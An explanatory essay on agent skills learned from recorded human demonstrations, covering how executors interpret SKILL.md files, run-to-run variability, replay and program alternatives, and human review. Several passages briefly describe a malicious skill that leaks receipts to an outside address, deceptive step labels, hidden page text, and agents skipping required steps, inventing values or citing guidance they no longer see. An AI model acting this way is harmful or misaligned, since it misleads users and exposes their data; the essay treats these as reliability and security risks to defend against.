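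With all three texts, GPT-5.5 booked the right restaurant for the right date and number of people, included the note and got a confirmation number. But with each of the first two texts, it failed the same four of the eight requirements: opening three alternatives, viewing the details of each, saving the top two, and refreshing the page to check that the changes had persisted. Someone who looked only at the confirmation would have thought all three attempts had succeeded.

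The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such differences occur. It also isn't purely a case of underdetermination, because GPT-5.5 had the user's full request every time, and the request explicitly mentions the alternatives and favourites. The two weaker texts evidently didn't get the executor to finish work it had already been told to do. Still, a reviewer given one SKILL.md file should remember that another method could have produced a quite different file from the same recording.

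The paper prints a complete skill for this task, and several of the skill's instructions are guesses. For "top" restaurants, it suggests sorting by "Top Rated" and taking the first two that qualify, though the user could have meant the two best suited to a party of ten. If the user gives no time, the skill keeps the site's default. This sensibly avoids inventing a time, but the booking was for an after-party, and the default could easily fall before the main party ends. The skill presents both instructions as fallbacks for when the user hasn't specified a preference, which is better than presenting them as facts. A reviewer still can't tell from the text whether the person in the recording cared about the ratings or the default time.

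### Common sense

Counting the rules that fit a demonstration may exaggerate the problem, because a language model doesn't assign them equal probability. It gives a low probability to the rule that an invoice is approved for being in the top row, since people rarely approve invoices for that reason. SMARTedit's designers had to build in such preferences by hand for one kind of work, whereas a language model has them for almost all office work.

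There is some evidence for this reply. In *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, Xing, Lin and Lieberman gave Claude Sonnet 4 vaguely worded Google Slides tasks, such as making a slide look more professional. It passed 76.7% of them without a demonstration. But the tests accepted any reasonable change. For "make title and subtitle consistent", any shared font size and weight would pass. The result shows that the model's defaults are sensible, but not that they match what a particular person wants.

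Sensible defaults are probably enough when a procedure follows the usual conventions. After seeing only the first invoice, a model would probably ignore the row and the supplier and keep the amount and the due date, which would be a good guess at most companies. But if this clerk handles only Acme's account and a colleague handles the other suppliers, those defaults would lead the model to ignore the most important condition, the supplier's name.

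The guess is also harder to see than it was in SMARTedit, which displayed its 40% and offered alternatives. A line in SKILL.md carries no probability unless the model states its uncertainty. A reviewer from outside the clerk's office will tend to share the model's assumptions, so a wrong guess will look natural to them. Common sense probably makes errors rarer, but the remaining ones are harder to spot. A good way to look for them is to ask the clerk what is unusual about their job and check the lines it affects.

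A model doesn't always apply common sense to a demonstration. Xing, Lin and Lieberman also tested 42 precisely worded tasks. On two of them, the model succeeded in all three attempts without a demonstration and failed in all three with one, whatever the demonstration's format. The demonstrations contained coordinates or colours that didn't suit the task, and the model apparently followed them. This is the opposite mistake to dropping Acme, because the model kept a detail that it should have ignored.

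### Structure and narration

Xing, Lin and Lieberman's experiment mainly tested how to present a demonstration to a model. They kept the recorded actions the same and changed only the format. One version was a flat numbered list, and another grouped the actions under named subgoals such as "Open text box tool". On the 43 vague tasks, the pass rate was 76.7% with no demonstration, 86.0% with the flat list and 90.7% with the grouped version. Both formats turned six failures into passes, but the flat list also turned two passes into failures. Adding preconditions, expected results and marked parameters to the groups made no measurable difference. On the precise tasks, no format helped overall.

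Grouping is probably worth doing, since software can do it automatically from the recording. The evidence that it beats a flat list is weak, because the difference is only two tasks out of 43, with one model and one application. A heading can show the executor that four keystrokes belong together and what they are for, but it doesn't settle which rule the demonstration followed. For example, a group of clicks headed "Approve the invoice" is easier to follow than the bare clicks, but all 16 rules are still possible because the heading doesn't specify which invoices to approve.

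Narration can supply that condition. A plain demonstration often can't because, as McDaniel explains in *Demonstrating the Hidden Features That Make an Application Work*, a demonstrator always has "variables inside his or her head" and may not notice them or may assume they are obvious. McDaniel's system, Gamut, let people build games by demonstration and highlight the objects that mattered. An earlier system, Cima, also let them mark objects to ignore. A clerk can do both by talking, for example by saying "I'm approving this because it's under 500" to mark the amount as relevant and "it just happens to be at the top" to mark the row as irrelevant.

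Recent work supports combining speech with demonstration, though mostly as a proposal. In a study reported in *Direct Manipulation and Natural Language Programming, Together at Last?* (2026), participants demonstrated an edit and then asked the system in words to generalise it. *Just Like This* (2026) recommends that agents keep speech aligned with the movements it accompanies and work out whether each movement is part of the desired behaviour, points to something or is incidental. It also recommends that agents show the user what they intend to do before any consequential action. Words alone may not be enough, since *ALLOY* (2025) reports that workflows generated from demonstrations captured users' intent better than prompts did. *Work2Skill* tested different kinds of evidence but not narration, so its results don't show how much narration would improve a learned skill.

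A stated reason can also be incomplete. The model can't conclude from "because it's due this week" that the amount is irrelevant, because the clerk may have left out a 500-euro limit that everyone in the office knows. It would help more if the clerk described an invoice they wouldn't have approved, such as "if this were over 500, I'd send it to my manager". That gives the model both the limit and what to do above it, neither of which appears in a recording of approvals.

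The clerk can only narrate what they know. McDaniel warns that a system won't learn how a behaviour works if its users don't know. If the clerk has never thought about two 400-euro invoices arriving from one supplier on the same day, their narration won't settle what the skill should do with them.

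## Why the same skill file can produce different behaviour

Even if every line of the expense skill matches what the clerk meant, two runs can end differently because the model interprets the text again each time.

The skill is only part of what the executor reads. In *Work2Skill*'s experiments, the software adds the skill's text to the end of the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request. The executor chooses each action based on this prompt, the request, the current screen and its record of earlier actions. An office agent may also have company rules and a long conversation in its context. If line 2 of the skill conflicts with a notice on the expense site, the model has to decide which to follow.

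The result therefore depends on at least five things:

behaviour = f(skill, model, tools, inputs, chance)

Someone reviewing SKILL.md sees only its instructions, but the agent's behaviour also depends on its tools, its inputs and chance. A harness, which is software such as Codex or Claude Code, connects the model to its tools and controls what enters its context. If the agent uses a plugin instead of the web form, as OpenAI's design allows, the default values may differ. The inputs include the receipt and whatever the site shows that day. The model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the results can vary between runs.

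### Opening the skill and following it

The agent carrying out the task may never open the skill file. *OpenSkillEval* (2026) examined 100 randomly chosen tasks per agent and found that agents read the supplied skill file in only about 48% of them. An agent that skips the file may still submit a claim by following its own idea of the procedure, and the clerk might not notice.

The most useful evidence on what happens next comes from *Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight models on 177 tasks covering 79 real skills and checked the agents' actions against each skill. It counted only requirements that a strong model would not meet without reading the skill. This is a harsh test, but it suits learned skills because people record a workflow largely for the parts that a competent outsider would get wrong.

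When agents did open the right skill, the best average compliance was 0.638, where 1 means meeting every requirement. Models followed prohibitions somewhat better, but GPT-5.5 still scored only 0.723 on them in Claude Code. If the clerk adds "never submit without asking me" to the expense skill, the executor will probably obey, but it may still submit without asking.

Compliance also depended on the harness. With the same skills and tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 0.625 in Claude Code and 0.490 in Codex. Installing ten skills instead of one made agents more likely to open none of them, especially agents with weaker models. A clerk who keeps recording new skills could therefore make the first one less reliable without editing it.

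Han and colleagues compared runs that opened a skill with runs of the same model and task without any skills. They found that when an agent followed the skill poorly, it completed less of the task than it did unaided. They attribute this to the model committing to the skill's tools or format and then not carrying the procedure through.

Agents also tend to drop steps that come after the visible work. *SLBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that requires an agent to delete clinical notes after processing them. The agent did the main job but left the notes and a summary on the disk. Across 86 such cases and six models, the share of unsafe outcomes reached 70%. That is not a typical failure rate, because the researchers picked instructions whose violation would do serious harm and wrote requests that tempted the agent to cut corners. Clearer text does help. Giving the agent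 a checklist of how the instructions depend on each other reduced violations by 63% on the cases it targeted.

### One skill, two executors

In *Work2Skill*, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B each wrote skills for the 64 office tasks, and each model then ran both sets of skills. The table gives average scores out of 100, with the percentage of tasks that earned full marks in brackets.

| Skill written by | Run by GPT-5.5 | Run by Qwen3.5-9B |
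|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no skill) | 74.73 (23.44%) | 24.27 (6.25%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.27 (48.44%) | 36.66 (14.06%) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75.81 (39.06%) | 34.11 (12.50%) |

With identical skill files written by GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 itself scored 85.27 and the other executor scored 36.66. This gap of about 49 points exists because GPT-5.5 is much better at operating a computer, not because the two executors read the text differently. The gap was about 50 points without any skill, and the skills raised both scores by similar amounts (10.54 and 12.39 points).

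The comparison still matters to an auditor because a skill that works with a strong model may fail most of the time with a cheaper one. The quality of the writing also affected the stronger executor's score more. GPT-5.5 scored 9.46 points higher with its own skills than with Qwen's, while Qwen scored 2.55 points higher with GPT-5.5's skills than with its own.

Comparing each executor with and without the skill is a better way to find out whether executors handle the same text differently. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for three models in three harnesses, running each of 87 tasks three times per condition. Skills raised the average pass rate in all nine combinations, but on 32 of the tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others.

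One of these tasks was to schedule exams. The skills recommended integer programming, an exact but demanding method, although the task also allowed simpler ones. In Codex, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved the task in all three runs without the skills and timed out in all three with them. In one of the runs that timed out, it made an error in the recommended method, fixed it, and then kept debugging until time ran out. GPT-5.5, also in Codex, solved the task every time with the same skills. In one run, its solver stopped early and it switched to a simpler method. Here the executors did treat the text differently, and a reviewer could not have predicted from the skills which of them would abandon integer programming.

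The figure of 32 tasks is probably too high, because results from only three runs per condition vary a lot by chance. If all nine combinations solved a task half the time, with or without the skill, chance alone would produce gains for some combinations and losses for others about 95% of the time.

Studies disagree about how well a skill's benefit carries over between models. *Signal or Noise?* (2026) found that the effects of web development skills were almost uncorrelated between any two of the four models it tested. *SkillEval* (2026) compared 18 models and found that, for most pairs, the tasks that benefited more from skills were largely the same for both models. Much of the disagreement may arise because *SkillEval* ignored small differences in benefit, which are often noise. Large effects probably carry over fairly well, but small ones may not carry over at all.

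### Small errors over many actions

The office demonstrations in *Work2Skill* average about 32 actions. Suppose an executor performs each action as intended with probability p, its errors are independent, and it never repairs one. A run of n actions then succeeds with probability pⁿ. With p = 0.99 and n = 32:

0.99³² ≈ 0.72

An executor that gets 99% of its actions right would therefore fail on more than a quarter of the claims. At 95% per action, only about 19% of runs would succeed. To succeed in 95% of runs, it could make only about one error in 600 actions.

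Real agents do repair some of their errors. If r is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the chance of a successful run becomes:

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]ⁿ

With p still at 0.99, repairing half the errors raises the success rate from 72% to about 85%, and repairing four-fifths raises it to about 94%. But an agent can only repair errors that it notices and can undo. It can't take back a sent email. It will usually see that a menu failed to open, but it may not see that it chose a plausible but wrong category. The remaining errors will therefore tend to be ones that a person would also find hard to spot.

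Errors are also unlikely to be independent. An agent that opens the wrong claim may then fill in three fields there, making four errors from one cause. At an error rate of 1% per action, a run of 32 actions contains 0.32 errors on average. If errors always came in groups of four, about 8% of runs would contain any, and the other 92% would succeed.

Errors can also be correlated across runs. If the executor always misreads handwritten tips, it will fail on every restaurant receipt with one but may handle train tickets perfectly. The overall success rate could still be 72%, but running the skill again on the same receipt wouldn't help. This kind of failure is easier to manage once somebody finds the pattern, because the clerk can process those receipts personally.

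### What repeated runs show

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the same OSWorld desktop tasks repeatedly, without skill files. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% in all ten. A clerk who saw one successful run could easily overestimate how reliable the agent was.

Their results also show that errors cluster by task. In an experiment with three attempts per task, GPT-5 succeeded in 57.6% of attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have solved about 19% of the tasks all three times (0.576³), but it solved 45.4% of them all three times. A successful run is therefore decent evidence that the agent can do that task again, but much weaker evidence that it can do a different one.

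Models can behave inconsistently even when randomness is removed from their choices. When the researchers made three smaller models always take the most probable next piece of text, two became more consistent and one became less so, but all three still succeeded on some attempts and failed on others. Cosmetic changes to the screen also reduced the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved on all three attempts, from 61.2% to 55.7%.

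Clearer instructions helped more. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. They used the benchmark's own grading scripts to do this, and a clerk has no equivalent. Still, replacing "looks right" in line 5 with a list of what a correct claim contains is probably one of the best edits a reviewer can make.

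The researchers then tried something closer to a skill by giving each model a written plan based on its earlier attempts at the same task. GPT-5 and Kimi 2.5 became more consistent, but Claude's share of tasks solved in all three attempts fell from 67.3% to 63.2%. A written procedure can therefore make an agent less consistent, even when it is based on the agent's own attempts.

There is less evidence on repeated runs with an actual skill. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) ran tasks five times each with skills that agents had created for themselves. Even for the most consistent of the three agents, results varied on 13 of 47 tasks. *MMG2Skill* (2026), which derives skills from guides, reran its experiments and found that average scores changed by only about two points. But average scores can hide variation in individual tasks, because one task that newly succeeds can cancel out another that newly fails.

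Variation between runs doesn't always matter. *Making Agents More Consistent* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) had four models write database queries for 42 questions, three times each. Depending on the model, the three queries differed on 38% to 74% of the questions. But these figures count any difference in the text, and differently worded queries can return the same data. The models were right all three times on 76% to 86% of the questions. A fixed script would have produced the same query every time, including any mistakes in it.

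None of these experiments repeatedly ran a desktop skill learned from a human recording, so there is no sound figure for how much such a skill's behaviour varies. The figure of 13 tasks in 47 is at best a rough guide. *Skill Roulette* (Lee, Lulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan for 20,400 trials with repeated identical inputs, but mainly to measure whether coding agents open a relevant skill. The results won't show how consistently an office agent carries out a skill.

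Variation makes both honest errors and malicious instructions harder to deal with. The clerk needs the skill to work on every claim, while an attacker may need a malicious instruction to work only once. Suppose a stranger's skill contains an instruction to send receipts to an outside address, and the executor follows it in 10% of runs. A single trial would probably show no leak, but the chance of at least one leak over 20 independent runs is about 88%.

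### When the model changes but the file doesn't

A model update can change what a skill does even though its file stays the same, but there is little direct evidence of how much. In *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower kind of stored skill, programs that choose where a model zooms in before clicking. They moved these skills from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, and from Sonnet 5.5 to Opus 5.5. In the final tests, the largest change in a skill's effect between Sonnet and Opus was 6.9 points, from lowering accuracy by 7.6 points to lowering it by 0.7. No skill detectably switched between helping and hurting. This is mildly reassuring, but the researchers tested only moves to a larger model from the same company, not moves between successive versions of one model.

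Switching to a better model can make the clerk's results worse without producing an error message. Suppose the skill contains the mistaken line "Choose Travel", and the current model has been ignoring it and filing hotel bills under Accommodation. A new model that follows instructions more faithfully would start filing them under Travel. But if the skill contains an unusual rule that the clerk did intend, such as filing airport hotel bills under Travel, a new model that relies more on common sense might start filing those bills under Accommodation.

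Approving a skill therefore makes sense only for a particular model and harness. *Signal or Noise?* recommends remeasuring a skill's effect whenever the skill, the project or the model changes. The clerk can't easily do this if the provider changes the model without notice, so a reviewer should find out whether the company can keep using a fixed version, and should record which version they saw working.

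## Replay, code and workflow graphs as easier forms to check

A skill written as text leaves many decisions to the executor, which makes them again on every run. Software could instead save the procedure as a log of clicks to replay, a program or a graph of steps, all of which leave fewer decisions open. Developers can also train a model on demonstrations, which stores the procedure in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

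| Form | What a reviewer can read | What stays hidden | When the interface changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | Every click and keystroke | Why the person made them | A click may land on the wrong thing |
| Program | Every step and condition | Values that a model supplies during the run | It usually stops with an error |
| Graph of steps | The steps and their order | How a model carries out each step | The model may find another way |
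| Free text | The instructions | How the executor will interpret them | The executor may find another way |
| Model weights | At most the training material | The procedure itself | The model may cope or fail, and a fix means retraining |

Badhe and colleagues rank the file-based forms by how much somebody can verify before a run. Nothing in a prose skill can be verified this way. Software can check the data format of a structured skill, and static inspection can check parts of a program. Formal contracts, which state what must be true before and after a run, allow the most checking but need special software, whereas a SKILL.md file works with almost any agent. The ranking seems right, though it is a judgement about the literature and not a measurement. They also point out that natural-language instructions can't be verified in any format, so adding a script to a skill doesn't make its prose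 any easier to check.

### Replaying one recording

An exact replay stores something like "click at 640, 412" and later clicks there. With the screenshots beside the log, a reviewer can check every action. But if the expense site adds a banner that pushes the form down, the click lands on whatever is now at that position.

Salesforce's research division designed GPA (GUI Process Automation) to make replay less fragile while keeping its fixed sequence. In its post *From One Demo to Reliable Automation*, the company promises "deterministic precision" from one recording, on the user's own machine, and calls GPA a research prototype. Zhao, Liew and colleagues (2026) describe the method in the underlying paper, *GPA*.

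The user performs the task once. For each click, GPA takes a screenshot, identifies the buttons, icons and text on it, and stores the clicked element with its neighbours. A language model then describes each step and marks the values that should vary, such as an email address. When the workflow runs, small local models read the screen, and no language model chooses the actions.

To find a button again, GPA first looks for an element that resembles the recorded one. It accepts this quick match only if the best candidate scores at least 0.9 out of 1 and clearly beats the others. For example, it would reject a match with candidate scores of 0.92, 0.90 and 0.30 because the top two are too close.

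A column of identical checkboxes always produces a tie, and then GPA uses the neighbours. Suppose the word "Edit" was 40 pixels to the right of the correct checkbox in the recording. A checkbox with "Edit" 40 pixels to its right is a good candidate, and one beside "Delete" is not. To allow for resized windows, GPA considers possible scales as well as positions. If the target is at (x, y) and the scales are sₓ and s_y, a neighbour with a recorded offset of (a, b) should appear at:

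(x + sₓa, y + s_y b)

In a window 1.5 times as wide, "Edit" should therefore be about 60 pixels away. GPA tries many combinations of position and scale and concentrates on those where the neighbours appear where expected. Close neighbours count for more, and a missing neighbour doesn't rule a position out.

Before acting, GPA calculates its confidence as C = L × S. L measures how well the neighbours fit the chosen position, and S measures how tightly the remaining guesses cluster around it. Because C is a product, one low value is enough to hold the action back. S is low when two buttons are equally plausible, and L is low when there is a single position but its surroundings are wrong. If C is below a threshold, GPA waits a second and looks again, and after a limited number of retries it fails the step. Salesforce describes this as pausing for human guidance.

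"Deterministic" accurately describes the order of the steps, but the search for a position uses random sampling, so its calculations would repeat exactly only with a fixed random seed. This probably matters little when the match is clear.

### How reliable GPA is

Zhao and colleagues compared GPA with Gemini 3 Pro on 16 desktop tasks, including reimbursement claims. Gemini worked from a text version of the same demonstration, so the test came close to comparing replay with a learned skill. GPA completed every task, in 34 seconds on average. Gemini succeeded 89.38% of the time and took 329 seconds. On the 11 longer tasks, which averaged about 27 steps, Gemini's success rate was 87.64%.

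This is promising, but 16 tasks is a small sample. If each task counts as one independent trial, a system that failed 17% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 16. The results also don't separate replays on a changed interface from the rest, so the main reason to expect GPA to be robust is its design.

GPA can't make decisions. The paper gives the example of a calendar widget, where the user has to work out how many months to click forward. GPA repeats the recorded clicks, so it works only for the recorded date. On an expense site with such a widget, it would fail on the first receipt with a different date, unless the clerk could type the date instead.

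The confidence check is also limited to whether GPA has found the recorded button, so it won't detect that the button is wrong for the receipt. If the clerk clicked Travel, GPA will click Travel for every hotel bill, with high confidence. The check runs before each action, which leaves the result of the last action unchecked. If the last step is a click on Submit and the site rejects the claim, GPA could still count the workflow as finished. To guard against this, the clerk could record one more step that is possible only on the confirmation page, such as clicking the new claim number.

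A reviewer can read much of a GPA workflow, but not all of it. In the paper's example, which drafts an email, one file lists ten steps such as "Click on Compose button". A second file holds the data for finding the button, including 512 numbers that represent each icon's appearance. A language model wrote the readable labels, and GPA doesn't use them to find buttons, so a label can describe a different button from the one GPA clicks. An accidental mismatch might cause confusion, but a malicious stranger could deliberately label a click on Send as "Save draft". A reviewer should therefore compare the labels with the recorded screens.

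Replay prevents one kind of attack. Text hidden on a website can't make GPA do something new, because no language model interprets the page during a run.

Other systems give up some of this predictability for flexibility. *Syll* (2026) keeps the recording as a reference path and compares the screen with what should appear based on the demonstration. It then decides whether to advance, wait or attempt a repair. *AppAgent-Claw* (2026) tries several methods of finding a target and keeps diagnostic information for when they fail.

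### Programs that have to pass a test

A program can include conditions, which a replay can't, and software can test the program by running it. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) built an agent that writes small Python functions from its own successful attempts at web tasks. The agent doesn't learn from human recordings, but the same kind of test could apply to programs written from them.

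When a model judges an attempt successful, the system removes the steps that caused errors and asks a model to turn useful parts into functions. In one case, the agent opened a page of reviews, searched for "satisfied" and reported two matches. The model wrote one function for opening the page and another for searching it, then rewrote the attempt to call these functions instead of using the clicks.

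The next step prevents a false pass. The original attempt ended by sending the answer "2" to the user. If that message stayed in the test, the test would give the right answer even with a broken search function. The system therefore deletes all ordinary actions after the last call to a new function, runs what remains on the website, and lets the agent finish the task from there. It keeps a function only if the run meets three conditions:

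- A model judges that the run solved the task.
- The run called at least one new function.
- Every such call changed something on the website.

Functions passed in only 15.6% of cases. A comparable system that saved text skills without running them added new skills in 31.4% of cases, so it presumably kept many that would have failed.

The test still has a serious gap because it reuses the task the function came from. For example, a function that always chooses Travel would pass a test on the original train ticket. The judge is also a model and can be wrong.

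On WebArena, a benchmark of 812 web tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 32.7% with no skills, 36.3% with text skills and 40.4% with programs. A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues on the shopping tasks suggests that testing the skills mattered more than writing them as code. The success rate was 32.6% with unverified text skills, 39.0% with skills that were generated and tested as programs and then converted to text, and 40.1% with programs that the agent could call. The main results put the text system at 34.8% on these tasks, so testing may have added closer to four points than six. People who prefer readable text can therefore get much of the benefit by testing skills before relying on them.

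Programs also leave some decisions to a model. The function for searching products takes the search box's identifier as an input, and the agent has to supply the right one. A reviewer can't tell from the function alone which box it will type into. *AutoRPA* (2026) puts more of this choice into the code, with Python that looks for a control by its text and type instead of its position.

When the researchers moved the skills from test websites to real ones, some programs stopped working. A function for sorting products was written for a drop-down menu, but Target's site opens a sidebar. The agent usually noticed and avoided the function. On the new sites, programs did better than text for shopping (90% against 80%) and for an online forum (76.7% against 56.7%), and slightly worse for maps (93.3% against 100%). These figures are rough because each site had only ten queries. They suggest that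 a brittle program is less of a problem if the agent can avoid it, although nobody will have reviewed what the agent does instead.

### Graphs with a model at every step

*ALLOY*, a browser extension from October 2025, turns a demonstration into a graph of subtasks. For trip planning, the subtasks might be finding attractions, finding restaurants and comparing flights, with lines showing which must finish before others can start. Users can add, remove and reconnect subtasks, edit the prompt behind each one, or demonstrate a step again. To reuse the workflow, they type what has changed, and the system replaces the old details.

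Each box contains an AI agent with its own prompt and tools. Ordinary code controls the order, so a reviewer can be confident that "submit the claim" won't start before "check the claim" has finished. Within its box, each agent has as much freedom as one following a text skill. The current version also has no conditions, loops or error recovery, so a check that finds a mistake still counts as finished and the submission step starts. The agent at that step can see the earlier result and might refuse to submit, but the graph doesn't require it to.

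Twelve people each did three web tasks, one with ALLOY, one by building a graph by hand and one by prompting a single agent. They were satisfied with the first result in 9 of 12 cases with ALLOY, 10 of 12 with handmade graphs and 7 of 12 with prompting. ALLOY's lead over prompting came entirely from the easiest task, writing social media posts, where ALLOY succeeded in 4 of 4 cases and prompting in 1 of 4. On the other two tasks, prompting did slightly better (6 of 8 against 5 of 8). Participants still rated ALLOY higher than prompting on those harder tasks and found it less mentally demanding. With so few people, both the ratings and the success counts are weak evidence.

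How people corrected their workflows is more useful to an auditor. They typically fixed the structure before a run, for example by letting two independent searches happen at the same time, and found faults in behaviour afterwards. One user discovered that an agent had used the wrong departure information only when it appeared in the output. The graph had helped with structural errors, which were the kind it displayed. Although it updated beside the browser throughout the demonstration, only 2 of the 12 participants noticed it changing.

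### Procedures inside a model's weights

Some researchers remove the text at run time. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a small set of additional weights on a skill's text and on example runs based on it, and the model then works without the body of SKILL.md in its context. One motive is that agents often leave skills unopened. *SkillCore* (2026) reports that only 3.2% of its agents' runs included a successful skill load followed by further actions.

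Weights are the hardest of these forms to audit. A reviewer can read the original skill and the training examples, but can't tell from them exactly what the model learned. If the clerk deletes "Choose Travel" from the file, the model may keep choosing Travel until somebody retrains it.

The model's references to its instructions also become unreliable. A common method is to record a model working with a skill and then train it on those recordings with the skill removed. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026) found that models trained this way referred to guidance they could no longer see in 12.2% to 46.0% of test runs. Preventing the models from learning the sentences that mention this guidance reduced such references by 72.5% to 94.6%. An auditor who finds "following the skill" in an agent's log should therefore confirm that the software loaded a skill.

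A trained model can also keep a skill but stop linking the user's request to it, as *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026) describes in models that learned several skills in turn. *GUI-AC* (2026) notes that trained models can also struggle with interface styles they haven't seen. The commercial recorders save files instead, which makes the results easier to review.

### One claim in three forms

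The category step of the clerk's expense claim shows what each form gives up. As a replay, it might read:

```
5. Click on Category menu
6. Click on Travel
```

As a program:

```
rules = {"train": "Travel", "hotel": "Accommodation"}
if receipt.kind not in rules:
    stop("No rule for this kind of receipt")
claim.category = rules[receipt.kind]
```

And as text:

```
2. Choose the category that fits the expense.
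```

The recording of a train ticket supports only the first entry in the program's rules. To support an entry for hotels, the clerk would have had to record a hotel claim too, or answer a question about hotels. The table shows what would probably happen in four situations.

| Situation | Replay | Program | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hotel bill | Files it under Travel | Files it under Accommodation | Probably chooses Accommodation |
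| A conference fee, never shown before | Files it under Travel | Stops | Chooses something plausible or asks |
| The Category menu moves slightly | Finds it, if it works like GPA | Finds it, if it searches by name | Finds it |
| The site starts requiring a project code | Leaves it blank, so the site rejects the claim | Leaves it blank, so the site rejects the claim | Asks for a code, finds one or makes one up |

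A reviewer could fill in the first two columns before any run, including the replay's mistakes. The third column has fewer obvious failures, but its entries are less certain, often using "probably" or "or". In the last row, a rejected claim takes up a few minutes of the clerk's time, whereas an invented project code could charge the wrong budget for months.

A sensible compromise is to let a model make the decisions that need judgement and keep every other step fixed. GPA supports this by letting an agent call a saved workflow as a tool. In Salesforce's example, an assistant reads a request in Slack, picks a calendar workflow and supplies the names, date and time, and GPA does the clicking. A reviewer then mainly has to check which workflow the agent picks and what values it supplies. This works best for values entered as text. The variables in the paper's example are all typed text, so a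 site where the clerk picks the category from a menu might need a separate recording for each category.

### When the text and the script disagree

Skill packages that include scripts already combine two of these forms. *SkillScriptBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 35,554 skill folders on GitHub and found script files in 4,981 (14%). An error can be in the instructions or in the script. SKILL.md may tell the agent to use an option that the script doesn't have, or the script may mishandle an option that SKILL.md describes correctly.

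One of the paper's examples is a package that renames files and needs a preview mode. The script must not rename files in that mode, and the command in SKILL.md has to include the option that turns it on. If somebody fixes only the script, an agent following the instructions will run the command without the option and rename the files.

To test how well models repair such faults, the researchers made four versions of each of 50 packages: one correct, one with faulty instructions, one with a faulty script, and one with both faults. Another 150 tasks, from 100 packages, had faulty scripts. A repair counted only if the scripts behaved correctly and the commands in the revised SKILL.md worked with them. Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, attempted every task three times.

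With access to the whole package, the models repaired on average 56.7% of the script faults in the four-version set but only 27.3% of the instruction faults. Models that could see and edit only the text did about as well on the instructions (27.0%). This weakness is surprising because people find prose easier to edit than code, and it matters to a clerk who asks a model to correct one line of a skill.

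Repairs also broke some packages that were already correct, and only 85.5% of these still worked after all three attempts. Liu and colleagues reduced both problems by adding a stage that maps the structure of the code, limits edits to the relevant places and then updates the instructions to match. The repair rate for faulty instructions rose to 69.3%, and the share of correct packages that still worked after all three attempts rose to 96.5%. *Reflect, Revise, Reuse* (2026) pursues a similar aim by keeping the plan, the methods for finding controls and the recovery rules in separate parts of the package, so that fixing one needn't affect the others.

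The researchers planted these faults themselves, so the results don't show how often real packages contradict themselves. Their test for mismatches is still worth copying. It runs each relevant command from SKILL.md with harmless inputs and checks that the script does what the text describes. For a recorded skill, this would catch an accident such as the clerk changing "Travel" in the text but not in the script. For a stranger's package, the reviewer also has to look for things the script does that the text never mentions, since a malicious author has reason to make SKILL.md look harmless.

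## What human reviewers see and how many errors they catch

The person who recorded the demonstration is usually the first to review the learned skill, and often the only one. Their advantage over other reviewers is that they know what they meant to demonstrate, but how much this helps depends on what the product shows them.

### The review screens

Claude puts the proposed skill on a card with buttons to save or dismiss it. According to Anthropic, the user has to expand a section called Content to read the skill, so a clerk can save one without seeing any of it. If the recording overlaps with a skill the clerk already has, Claude proposes changes to that skill instead, and the card shows its name and an Update button. An update needs more care than a new skill, because a clerk who has just recorded a hotel claim may be approving a change to how the agent files train tickets.

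The clerk can compare the text with what happened by opening the "Recorded demonstration" step in the same task and looking through the screenshots. These can confirm that the clerk chose Travel, but they don't include the audio, so they can't confirm what the clerk said while choosing it. The clerk should also remember whether the recording reached its limit of about ten minutes. At that point it stops automatically, and Claude works from whatever it has, just as if the clerk had clicked Done. A skill from a recording that was cut off may lack its last steps, which in office work tend to be the final check and the submission.

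Codex drafts a skill from the recording and lets the user ask for changes. OpenAI recommends using these changes to add "hidden preferences", such as naming conventions, default values and decision points, so it evidently expects recordings to miss them. It also suggests that before recording, users tell Codex the goal and which inputs may vary, which gives them something to compare the draft with. OpenAI's guide doesn't mention a way to view the recording beside the draft, or how long the company keeps the recording, so users probably have to check the skill from memory.

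Microsoft's Skill Recorder gives a reviewer the most material to check. After the user clicks Analyze, the app displays the intent it has reconstructed and an ordered list of steps, and the user can edit both. It saves recordings on the user's computer, so they are still available after the skill is created. The user can also open a read-only preview of the whole SKILL.md file. If they then install or export the skill, the app uses exactly that text, and if they edit the plan, it discards the preview. This helpfully prevents the user from reviewing one version and unknowingly installing another.

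But the user can install the skill without opening the preview. The project description, which codekk reproduces, adds that reviewing the file provides visibility into the instructions, "not a security guarantee". That warning is fair for malicious text, but for honest errors the bigger problem is that people can skip the SKILL.md file. The list of steps describes only what the clerk did once. To write SKILL.md, which describes what an agent should do every time, the app generalises from that one example and favours the agent's own tools over the recorded clicks. A clerk could therefore confirm that every step in the list is accurate and still install a skill with the wrong rule in it.

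### Twenty people reviewing finished runs

None of the three companies' descriptions includes figures on how many errors users find this way. The closest evidence comes from a study of the slightly different job of judging a run that an agent has already finished. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program called Trace2Flow that turns the log of a finished run into a graph. Each box is one step, and the lines show how data passed between steps. Users can click a box to see that step's inputs, settings and outputs, and can run the step again.

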